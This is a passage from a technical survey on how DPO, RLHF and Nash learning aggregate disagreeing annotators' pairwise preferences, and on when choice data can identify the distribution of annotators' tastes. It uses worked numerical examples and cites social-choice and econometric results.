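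If "cat" and "feline" form a nest and all utilities are zero, the nest has a weight of 2^λ and "dog" has a weight of 1. The probability of choosing "dog" is 33% when λ is 1, which gives the ordinary logit, and 48% when λ is 0.1, close to the realistic 50%. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on travel choices, points out that nesting relaxes IIA only partially. The odds between two options in the same nest still don't depend on any other option, and the odds between options in different nests depend only on what those two nests contain.

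Nesting also suggests why triangle sums might not be zero for text. Suppose an answer, its corrected version and an unrelated answer have utilities of 0, 1 and 0, and the original and its correction share a nest with λ = 0.5. People choose the corrected version over the unrelated answer 73% of the time and split evenly between the original and the unrelated answer. They choose the corrected version over the original 88% of the time, because the two are so alike that the improvement is easy to see. The triangle sum from the corrected version to the original, to the unrelated answer and back is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Here, an analyst who knows which responses belong together can detect their similarity from pairwise choices, but couldn't if the original and the corrected version were equally good.

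The correlated probit model doesn't need predefined nests, but pairwise choices aren't enough to identify it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices of the best of three options identify the model's average utilities and correlations, up to the usual level and scale. They tested the model by using a person's ranking of four items to predict the same person's choice between two others. On one artificial dataset with strong correlations and equal average utilities, accuracy was 79%, compared with 50% for the logit model. On real data about jokes, films and sushi, the largest gain was about two percentage points, on one of the sushi datasets, and most of the other datasets showed no clear gain. The experiments didn't include responses from language models, for which correlated tastes might matter more.

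Researchers who train language models have also tried replacing scores with pairwise preference models. Such a model reads both responses together and returns the probability that people will choose one over the other, so it can represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) criticizes these models because the number of evaluations they require grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 evaluations, while scoring them with a reward model takes 64. The paper instead separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

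When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes methods that look for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response and the policy whose response people prefer wins. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. For the cycle with three probabilities of 0.70, it writes each response a third of the time. Unlike DPO's ranking, this result doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair, as long as the preference model is accurate for every pair.

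Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approach approximates maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns a probability distribution over the options. In their example with colours, the rule always picks blue, whether or not green is in the dataset, and adding clones of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others. But if 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the rule gives it a probability of 1, just as it would if everyone preferred it. Only a penalty for moving away from the reference policy would leave any probability for the response that the other 49% wanted.

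## Reading a single reward when annotators disagree

Training one policy on the choices of people who disagree requires deciding how much weight to give each person's preferences. The DPO loss has only an implicit rule for this. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) warned in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that a model of a single annotator may work badly for a population with differing preferences.

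Suppose each annotator follows the logit model exactly, but their rewards differ. The data then reflect the pooled choice probability, the share of the mixed population that chooses one response over another:

P(a over b) = the average over annotators of σ( r(a) − r(b) ).

DPO fits a single reward gap whose σ matches the share of comparisons in which annotators choose *a*. Because σ flattens out at large gaps, the fitted gap usually differs from the annotators' average gap. If half the annotators are indifferent and the other half prefer *a* by 4, the average gap is 2, and a single person with that gap would choose *a* in 88% of comparisons. The mixed population chooses *a* in only 74%, so DPO's implicit gap is 1.05.

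A logit model can always fit pooled choices between two responses perfectly, but with three or more responses, usually no set of rewards reproduces the pooled choices exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove this with an equal mix of two kinds of annotator, whose rewards for three responses are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. The triangle sum in their example is only 0.03, and a developer would need roughly 140,000 judgments of each pair to distinguish it from zero. So a logit model can fit pooled choices almost perfectly even though its rewards aren't the average rewards.

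### How disagreement shrinks a reward gap

If the annotators' reward gaps for a pair are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, a simple formula gives a good approximation to the gap that DPO fits:

fitted gap ≈ m / √(1 + 0.39 s²).

To derive it, replace σ(z) with the normal distribution function at 0.63z, which has the same slope at zero. Averaging a normal distribution function over normally distributed gaps gives another normal distribution function, with its argument divided by the square root above. Converting back to the logistic scale gives the formula. (The number 0.39 is 0.63 squared, or one eighth of pi.)

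With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the fitted log-odds are about 0.62 by approximation and 0.61 when computed exactly. At 0.61, people choose the better response 65% of the time, instead of the 73% that log-odds of 1 would give.

If the standard deviation of the reward gap across people were the same for every pair, disagreement would only change the unit of reward, as a larger noise scale does. But people disagree more about some pairs than others. Suppose everyone prefers a concise answer to a rambling one by 1, while the gap between two answers about a divisive policy has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6. DPO fits a gap of 1 to the first pair and about 0.5 to the second, although the second pair's average gap is twice as large. A small implicit gap may therefore mean that people barely care, or that they care a great deal and disagree.

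### Reversals

When the reward gap between two responses is normally distributed across annotators, the fitted gap is smaller than the average gap but has the same sign. With other distributions, the signs can differ. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer response a by 10 and 70% prefer response b by 1. The average gap favours a by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, but annotators choose a only 48.8% of the time, so the fitted reward puts b ahead by 0.05.

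Raising the minority's gap from 10 to 1,000 would raise the average to 299 but leave the share of choices for *a* at 48.8%, because the minority already chooses *a* almost every time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a nearly identical example with the same 70–30 split and conclude that the harm to the population can be arbitrarily large.

Shirali and colleagues give an example that resembles a content-moderation problem. Nine out of ten annotators prefer a response by 0.5 units of reward, while the tenth finds it offensive and prefers the alternative by 10.5. On average, annotators prefer the alternative by 0.6, yet they choose the offensive response 56% of the time.

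Aouad and colleagues also describe the general pattern when each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of features, with the weights forming that annotator's taste vector, w. If the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the fitted taste vector is proportional to a weighted average of all the annotators' taste vectors. Each annotator's weight in this average is the mean of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is that annotator's probability of choosing the first response. This weight is largest for an annotator who chooses either response with equal probability and close to zero for one whose choices are nearly certain.

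They overstate the result when they infer that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. As an annotator's taste vector grows, its weight shrinks, but the product of the two levels off instead of falling to zero. With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, an annotator with a taste of 10 pulls the fit about 1.9 times as hard as one with a taste of 1, and so does an annotator with a taste of 100. In the 30–70 example, the minority also still affects the fit, but its influence has an upper limit.

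### Why DPO follows the Borda score

With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by Borda score, which is the probability that annotators prefer a response to a random alternative from the dataset. This holds whether or not the logit model fits the annotators' choices.

The proof is short. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. If we raise the implicit reward of one response y slightly, the average loss changes in proportion to

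(fitted probability that y beats a random alternative) − (Borda score of y).

At the minimum of the loss, the model reproduces every response's Borda score exactly, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. The model's fitted Borda score for a response y is the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over random alternatives z. That average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so responses with higher Borda scores always have higher implicit rewards.

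*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equality in this proof back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought the result to RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues adapted it to DPO.

The theorem can fail for a restricted reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a result by Ge and colleagues in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the fitted model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. This can't happen with an unrestricted model, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

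### The mix of responses can change the winner

When annotators disagree, the Borda order can depend on how the developer samples the responses. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common groups of annotators. The last three rows of the table below assume that the developer samples the three responses equally often, the reference policy is uniform and β is 1.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
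| First group's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Borda score | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.468 |
| DPO policy | 0.366 | 0.342 | 0.292 |
| Policy for the average reward | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 |

The average reward is highest for b, but DPO ranks a first. People choose b over a 50.2% of the time. However, they choose a over c 57.5% of the time and b over c only 52.0%. The second group's reward for b is 5 higher than its reward for c, though b would beat c almost as often if the gap were 3.

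The order of a and b therefore depends on how often they are compared with c. Suppose a and b are equally common in the dataset. If c makes up 2% of the responses, the direct comparison between a and b outweighs their comparisons with c, and b has a Borda score of 0.5014 against 0.5005 for a. If c makes up 4%, a leads by 0.5020 to 0.5018. The order changes when the share of c reaches about 3.7%. Unlimited data wouldn't prevent this, because these scores are exact probabilities rather than estimates.

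Near that threshold, a and b are almost tied, so the switch alone hardly changes the policy. The larger problem is that DPO gives b about 34% of the probability, while a policy trained on the average reward would give it 51%.

The DPO order also depends on how noisy the annotators' choices are. If the noise scale rises from 1 to 2 and the three responses are equally common, b overtakes a and the DPO order matches the average. With more noise, choice probabilities change more nearly in proportion to the gap between responses, so they better reflect how strongly people feel.

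Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers split the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned towards neither party or declined to say (7%). They then estimated each group's reward for each option, assuming its members chose by the logit formula.

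Option D had the highest average reward. It was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of the small unaffiliated group. When the options were sampled equally, C had the highest Borda score, even though every group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options changed which one had the highest Borda score.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These are survey answers rather than judgments of chatbot responses, and people may differ more sharply in their attitudes than in how they judge the quality of a summary.

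### Why anonymous choices can't reveal the average

No loss can recover the average reward if the data are anonymous, meaning that nothing in them shows which choices came from the same annotator. When every record comes from a new, unlabelled annotator, the population affects the data only through the pooled choice probabilities. Two populations with the same pooled probabilities therefore can't be told apart from the data, even if their average rewards differ.

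The average gap favours a by 2.3 in the 30–70 population, while everyone in a second population prefers b by 0.05. People choose a 48.8% of the time in both, so anonymous choices don't identify even the sign of the average gap.

Any average reward gap is compatible with any pooled probability p strictly between 0 and 1. If a share of annotators smaller than both p and 1 − p has a reward gap of G, some common gap for everyone else makes the pooled probability equal p. However extreme G becomes, the first group can't change the pooled probability by more than its own share, so everyone else's gap stays within fixed limits. Changing G can therefore move the average to any positive or negative number.

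Comparing more responses doesn't help. Shirali and colleagues multiply any population's rewards by a large number, such as 1,000, and add indifferent annotators until the original population makes up only one person in 1,000. The average rewards stay the same, but every pooled choice probability is now within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. A larger multiplier would bring the probabilities as close to 50% as we like. No amount of data therefore guarantees that a method will order the average rewards more reliably than a random guess.

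These constructions depend on a few people having enormous rewards. If utilities can only lie between 0 and 1, the choices narrow down the average. Suppose the noise scale is 0.2, so that someone who values a at 1 and b at 0 chooses a over b 99.3% of the time. If the population's choices split evenly between a and b, the average utility of a minus that of b can be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.21. At one extreme, 42% of people prefer a by 1 and 58% prefer b by 0.35. Econometricians call this partial identification, because the data limit the average to a range instead of a single number.

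Aouad and colleagues assume that annotators' rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, the more popular response in each pair is the one with the higher average reward. If responses a and b have the same average reward, every annotator who leans towards a has a counterpart who leans equally far towards b, so the pooled choices split evenly. As the average reward of a rises above that of b, the share choosing a rises above one half.

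Their sign estimator uses this by replacing the logistic loss with a count of the choices that the fitted reward gets wrong. In a simulation with digital twins, which are language models imitating real survey respondents, rewards fitted this way disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard method. The simulation didn't impose symmetry. But when a small group feels strongly and a large group feels weakly, as in the 30–70 example, symmetry fails and the sign estimator also picks b. We can't detect this failure from anonymous choices on that pair, because a symmetric population could produce the same 48.8%.

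### Is the average the right target?

So far we have judged DPO by the average reward and found that it falls short. Shirali and colleagues defend the average as a standard with an argument about what choices can reveal. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards for a prompt doesn't change that person's choices. A rule for combining people's rewards should therefore rank responses the same way whatever constant we add for each person. If the rule compares responses using only people's rewards for them, then under mild conditions it must rank them by a weighted sum of those rewards.

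The argument excludes some well-known alternatives. Nash welfare, for example, multiplies people's rewards to favour responses that are good for everyone. If two people both assign a reward of 2 to response a, and assign rewards of 3 and 1 to response b, the products are 4 and 3, so a wins. Adding 10 to all of the second person's rewards changes the products to 24 and 33, so b wins, although both people would make the same choices as before. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person fails in the same way.

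But this shows only that choices can't support such rules. If fairness to the worst-off person matters, a developer could look for other information to determine the missing constants, for example by asking people which responses they find unacceptable. Dropping the goal because the data can't measure it would repeat the mistake that Koopmans and Reiersøl warned against.

The argument also doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights seem natural, and Shirali and colleagues say that any other choice needs a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Aouad and colleagues appeal to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It derives a weighted sum from assumptions about how individuals and society should choose under uncertainty, but it doesn't determine the weights either.

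Equal weights are also hard to interpret unless everyone's reward is in the same units. Choices measure each person's utility only relative to that person's own noise scale. In the 30–70 example, the minority might feel ten times as strongly as the majority, or everyone might feel equally strongly, with a utility gap of 1, while the minority chooses ten times as consistently. In the second case, the average utility favours b by 0.4, so the fitted reward ranks the two options correctly.

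Even unlimited choices from every annotator, all labelled by name, wouldn't show which description is right, because they would reveal each person's rewards only in units of that person's noise. Someone would still have to decide how to convert between people. Averaging the rewards without converting them gives more weight to people who answer consistently, who may be experts or just people with more time. The Pew comparison has the same weakness, because option D comes out ahead on average only if the noise scale is the same in every political group.

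### Borda, majority and proportional rules

If pairwise choices don't identify the average, and the average isn't clearly the right goal, the Borda score may be a reasonable goal in itself. It favours responses that do well against many alternatives, so it tends to select compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents this as broad acceptability, and repeats the classic complaint that the Borda score rewards blandness.

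Shirali and colleagues give an example of the complaint. One third of people love long summaries, one third love short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward, but people choose them over either of the others 50.3% of the time, so they have the highest Borda score. Whether that is a failure depends on the use, since a developer writing one summary for everybody might well want the medium one.

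The dependence on sampling is harder to defend, because a compromise between people's wishes shouldn't change when a developer adds more examples of a third response.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for majority rule instead. In their example with colours, training favours red even though three of the five people rank blue first, which they find counterintuitive. Head-to-head majorities don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, so majority rule avoids the main objection to Borda. But it also ignores how strongly people feel. It picks b in the 30–70 example and the response that one person in ten finds offensive.

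Some developers unintentionally adopt a version of majority rule when they collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Training on these verdicts implements the Copeland rule, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

A proportional rule would give each view a share of the model's answers that matches its support. The simplest version is random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as a leading example of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Averaging reported rewards lacks this property, since people could shift the average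 in their favour by exaggerating.

With two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a DPO-trained policy produces each response in proportion to how often annotators chose it in the pooled data. In the 30–70 example, it produces *a* 48.8% of the time, although only 30% of annotators prefer *a*. The other 18.8 percentage points come from members of the majority who choose *a* by chance. Matching the share of annotators who prefer each response would require separating noise from taste, which anonymous choices don't allow. A policy that did match those shares would still produce the offensive response 90% of the time, because nine in ten people prefer it, no matter how strongly the tenth objects.

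Protecting minorities is difficult under any rule that uses anonymous data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that an egalitarian would treat general indifference very differently from a bitter 50–50 division, but the choices look the same in such data.

### How much average utility a method can lose

For those who accept average utility as the goal, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far a method can fall short of it. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise scale T, which assumes away the problem of comparing utilities between people. For the worst possible population and with unlimited data, a method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, so the best possible distortion is 1.

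Write q for 1/T, so that a larger q means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (q/2) · (1 + exp(−q)) / (1 − exp(−q)).

D is the slope of the logit curve at zero divided by its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1. It measures how much more a weak preference affects the choice probability, per unit of utility, than a strong one.

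The proof uses a population whose choices don't reveal which response has the highest average utility. With q = 5, suppose 20% of people assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response, while the remaining 80% assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other response. The many weak preferences cancel the few strong ones, so every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. The average utility is 0.20 for a and 0.08 for each of the others. With many responses, any method will probably miss a and choose a response whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

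Nash learning, in which two policies compete for people's preference, achieves this bound exactly. DPO and RLHF are equivalent in this analysis. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, they put all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score, and their distortion is at most D².

| q | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning (D) | Upper bound for DPO and RLHF (D²) |
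|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large q, DPO's worst-case loss is a factor of at least about q, or twice that of Nash learning. The losses grow as people choose more consistently, because how strongly anyone feels can't be inferred from perfectly consistent choices. The 30–70 example fits this framework with q = 10 if the minority values a at 1 and b at 0, while the majority values a at 0 and b at 0.1. The average utility is then 0.30 for a and 0.07 for b. Without a constraint keeping the policy near the reference, Nash learning and DPO both lead to b, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 4.3.

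Limiting how far the policy may move can make DPO and RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in q. In one example, q is 10 and one person in 5,000 assigns a utility of 1 to response b and 0 to responses a and c. Everyone else assigns 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats it 0.0245% of the time and a only 0.0223%. If 99.995% of the responses drawn for comparison are c, this small difference decides the Borda order, and b ranks above a.

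Now suppose the reference policy almost never produces c. Training can't make c common within the divergence limit, so it moves probability from a to b, even though a's average utility is 500 times b's. Nash learning keeps its bound of D in such cases because it compares its policy directly with every policy within the limit.

This example requires the comparisons to come almost entirely from responses that the model never writes. Developers who sample pairs from their own starting model face a much milder problem, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. The newer *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyzes the mismatch between the compared responses and the model's own for RLHF with clipped rewards. The exponential bound is better read as a warning about training on responses unlike the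 model's own than as evidence that ordinary RLHF does badly.

If developers choose correlated pairs of responses instead of drawing each response independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for a given q. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes of a varied public and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

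*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) favours Copeland among rules that always return a single winner. The majority verdicts that some developers train on may therefore harm average utility less than they appear to. However, the guarantee is for a rule applied to complete majorities, and a dataset with a few labels per pair gives only rough estimates of those majorities.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops the requirement that a policy treat all users alike. If half of all users value only one response and half value only another, any policy that ignores group membership gives an average utility of 0.5, while one that uses it can reach 1. The paper's method trains a single policy that uses group membership and achieves a distortion of at most D within every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap.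 If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to produce, the group's distortion approaches 1.

One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. It trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with separate ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are modest, and people disagree only mildly about coffee.

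## Collecting data that reveal different tastes

To train a policy that serves different groups of people differently, a developer needs data on how their tastes differ. Asking annotators about their age or politics helps only if those differences matter, and developers often can't tell in advance which differences do. They can instead try to infer what kinds of annotators there are from the choices themselves, but whether this is possible depends on how they collect the choices.

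### A population of taste vectors

Suppose again that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as relevance, length and style, with the annotator's taste vector w supplying the weights. Write ψ(i) for the features of response i and w · ψ(i) for their weighted sum. An annotator with tastes w picks response 1 from a menu with probability

exp(w · ψ(1)) / (sum of exp(w · ψ(i)) over all responses i on the menu).

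The share of the population that picks response 1 is this probability averaged over the distribution of w. Economists call this the random-coefficients logit model, or mixed logit, and have used it since two 1980 studies of the car market. As before, the weights are in units of each annotator's own noise.

One choice between two responses per annotator doesn't identify the distribution of w, so a developer can't work out from such data how many people hold each view and how strongly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a counterexample in which half the annotators have tastes w and the other half have the opposite tastes, −w. If the first half choose a response with probability σ(z), the second half choose it with probability σ(−z), which is 1 − σ(z). The average is 50% for every pair, whatever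 w is, which is also what it would be if no annotator cared about any of the features.

### What single pairs reveal

The problem also arises in populations that aren't evenly divided. If one annotator has tastes w and another has tastes −w, then between them they choose each response in a pair half the time, just as two indifferent people would. We can therefore replace any two such annotators with two indifferent people without changing any pairwise choice probability.

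For example, suppose 60% of annotators have tastes w and 40% have tastes −w. Their choices are identical to those of a population in which 20% have tastes w and 80% are indifferent. Or suppose there is one feature, and the weights on it are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of people then have a negative weight, and each of them can be matched with someone who has the opposite weight. The same choices would come from a population in which 62% are indifferent and nobody has a negative weight. (An analyst who assumes a normal distribution can recover its standard deviation, but only because the assumption rules out the second population.)

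Single pairs therefore reveal only the asymmetric part of the distribution, meaning how many more people there are at w than at −w. This part still determines the population's average tastes, because a person at w and a person at −w cancel out in the average.

Choices between very similar responses show the average taste most clearly. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when everybody's reward gap is small, the pooled choice probability is about one half plus a quarter of the average gap. In the earlier population, 30% prefer one response by 10 and 70% prefer the other by 1. Suppose these gaps arise because the minority's favourite has one more unit of a single feature. People choose it 48.8% of the time, although the average taste favours it. If it has only a tenth of a unit more, the gaps shrink to 1 and 0.1, and people choose it 55% of the time.

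This is consistent with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that anonymous choices can't reveal the average, because their proof allows any rewards, so choices between one pair of responses give no information about any other pair. Here, the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of known features connects large differences with small ones. That assumption is strong, and the responses must also be similar enough that reward gaps are small even for the people with the strongest tastes. Annotators may not notice such small differences, and choices close to 50–50 require a lot of data. Distinguishing 55% from an even split would take several hundred choices.

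### Adding a third option

Asking people to choose among three answers can distinguish populations whose pairwise choices are identical. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer are equally good apart from length, and each is one unit longer than the last. In each of the populations below, people split 50–50 on every pair.

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
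| Half have a weight of 2 on length, half −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Half have a weight of 4 on length, half −4 | 49% | 2% | 49% |

Annotators who like long answers and annotators who dislike them are both less likely than indifferent ones to pick the medium answer from a menu of short, medium and long. An annotator with weight z on length picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(z) + exp(−z)), which is the same for z and −z and falls as z moves away from zero. Opposite tastes therefore both lower the medium answer's share, whereas their effects cancel in pairwise choices. For small z, the probability is about 1/3 − z²/9, so we can estimate the average squared weight from how far the share falls below one third. Subtracting the square of the average weight gives the variance. Menus with larger differences between the answers carry information about higher powers of z.

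Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that such menus identify the whole distribution of tastes, without any assumption about its shape. One choice per annotator is enough if there are unlimited annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for preference data with four conditions.

Each menu must have at least three options. Developers often sample several responses to a prompt anyway, so they could show annotators three and ask for the best one. They would then have to fit the random-coefficients model, because a plain logit fitted to larger menus can reverse the rewards when some responses are near-duplicates.

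The features must also be able to take any values in some region around zero. Since only differences between responses affect choices, this means that responses must differ slightly in every feature and in every combination of features. If long answers in a dataset are always more cautious, no number of annotators will separate a taste for length from a taste for caution. The theorem doesn't need extreme differences, and developers can make small edits to a response more easily than extreme ones. But the features must be known. Economists can list the price and fuel consumption of a car, while the features of a text are usually numbers a network computes from it, and nobody can vary those one at a time.

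Annotators' tastes must be independent of the features of the prompts and responses they compare. Randomly assigning prompts and responses to annotators achieves this. Logs from a deployed chatbot usually lack this independence because users write their own prompts. If programmers ask most of the programming questions and also like short answers, the data confound their taste for short answers with the subject of the questions.

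The last condition, called the Carleman condition, is that the averages of the powers of w are finite and grow slowly enough that together they determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it, as does any distribution with an upper limit on how strong tastes can be. It fails for the lognormal distribution, which economists often use for tastes that have the same sign for everybody.

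The theorem also assumes that each annotator's choices follow the logit formula. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, point out that earlier proofs either assumed a known distribution for the random shocks, as Fox and colleagues do, or needed a feature that varies over an extremely wide range. Without either requirement, they show that the average, variance and higher moments of the tastes can be identified if the shocks are independent of tastes and the analyst fixes the scale. Those moments determine the full distribution in some families, such as the normal.

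### When everyone agrees about one feature

The counterexample requires people with exactly opposite tastes. If every annotator puts a positive weight on accuracy, nobody has an opposite, because the opposite would have to prefer errors. No two annotators' tastes can then cancel, so the asymmetric part is the whole distribution.

Suppose everyone gains 2 from the correction of an error, while half gain 2 from extra length and half lose 2. If two responses differ only in length, people choose each half the time overall. If the long response is also correct and the short one contains the error, the people who like length choose the long one 98% of the time. For the others, accuracy and brevity cancel out, so they choose it half the time, and the pooled probability is 74%. It would be 88% if nobody cared about length. The disagreement about length therefore affects the pooled choices when the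 responses also differ in accuracy.

Econometricians have known a general version of this since a 1998 paper by Ichimura and Thompson. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Methods for Binary Response Models with Random Coefficients* (Gu and Koenker, 2018) describes the requirement geometrically. Each person's weights are treated as a direction in space, and all the directions must lie in one hemisphere. This holds if one feature's weight has the same known sign for everybody. The analyst can then set that weight to 1 and measure the others relative to it. In Gu and Koenker's study of commuters in Washington, DC, that feature is price, since nobody wants to pay more for the same journey. The result doesn't assume logit shocks, but the features have to vary enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. Allen and Rehbeck list it among the results that need a feature with a very wide range.

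In preference data, accuracy is the natural candidate for a quality that every annotator values. Annotators clearly differ over length, caution and political slant, and even politeness irritates some people. A developer can check the assumption about accuracy by including pairs in which one response is far more accurate than the other. As the accuracy gap widens, the share of annotators who choose the accurate response approaches the share who put a positive weight on accuracy. If 3% still pick a response full of obvious errors, either they value something that goes with the errors or they're clicking at random.

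Estimating the distribution from such data is harder than identifying it. In Gu and Koenker's method, each choice rules out half of the possible taste vectors for that person, and the boundaries from all the choices cut the space of tastes into cells. The method then finds the cell probabilities that best explain the choices, but the choices don't determine where within a cell the tastes lie. With 1,000 comparisons, there can be about 500,000 cells for two unknown weights and more than 10²³ for ten, so the method can't be applied directly to the thousands of features in a language model.

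### A small number of types

Another way to make pairs informative is to assume that there are only a few kinds of annotator. In a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, each annotator belongs to one of two types, and each type has its own reward for every response. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if there are at least five responses and the data cover every pair, then for almost all parameter values, anonymous pairwise choices identify both sets of rewards and the share of each type, up to swapping the types' labels.

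Four responses aren't enough because they form only six pairs, which give six probabilities for seven unknowns: three reward gaps for each of the two types, plus the share of the first type. Five responses give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. If people choose from menus of three instead of pairs, four responses are enough, because the four possible menus give eight probabilities for the seven unknowns.

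Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues checked for one directly in a numerical example. They wrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used algebra software to confirm that the example has a single solution, apart from swapping the two types. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this to all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of falling in. An induction step extends the result to more than five responses.

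The exceptions include any mix of two types with opposite tastes, such as the 60–40 population. Zhang and colleagues call such parameter values pathological and suggest that analysts might assume them away. That seems too optimistic for opinions about politics or religion, where one group may well like a response for the same reason another dislikes it. Real groups won't be exact opposites, but if they come close, very different mixtures will produce nearly the same choices, and a developer would need an enormous amount of data to tell them apart.

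Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, distinguish this generic identifiability from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. The mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is only generically identifiable. The two properties can differ widely even with much richer data. If every annotator ranks the same ten responses, mixtures of up to 24 types are generically identifiable, but strict identifiability already fails at six types. The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers only two types, and Fang and colleagues describe many questions as still open for mixtures of more types when the data contain only pairs.

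The theorem also needs accurate probabilities for all ten pairs among five responses, which ordinary preference datasets, with one pair per prompt, don't provide. It assumes, too, that there really are two types. If tastes vary continuously, fitting two types will still produce two sets of rewards, but they may not describe anybody.

### Identified but hard to estimate

Even when the conditions of Fox and colleagues hold, some questions about the distribution have no precise answer at realistic sample sizes. An estimate's error usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, proves that no estimator can achieve this rate for the distribution function of tastes in the random-coefficients logit model, or for its quantiles. The distribution function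 gives the share of people whose weight is below some cutoff, which determines, for example, what share of annotators prefers longer answers.

The share of people who prefer longer answers is hard to estimate because choice probabilities change smoothly with tastes, while whether someone counts as preferring them changes abruptly at zero. Someone with a weight of 0.01 on length counts as preferring longer answers, and someone with a weight of −0.01 doesn't. Yet when offered two responses one unit apart in length, the first person chooses the longer one 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Moving people from just below zero to just above it therefore changes the share but hardly changes the data. The Fisher information about the share is zero, even though the share is identified.

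How slowly the estimates improve with more data depends on the problem. Escanciano notes that in some similarly smooth problems, such as removing measurement error from data, the estimation error often shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. At that rate, halving the estimation error means squaring the sample size, for example from ten thousand choices to a hundred million. The usual remedy is to assume a particular shape for the distribution or a small number of types, which restores precision if the assumption is right.

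Fox, Kim and colleagues propose a practical method, constrained regression, in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*. The analyst lists many possible taste vectors, calculates the choice probabilities that each implies, and finds the mix of vectors that best matches the observed choices. The weights in the mix can't be negative and must sum to one. The method is easy to program, but Escanciano's limit still applies. The list also grows quickly with the number of features, reaching a million taste vectors with ten values for each of six features.

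### Linking one person's choices

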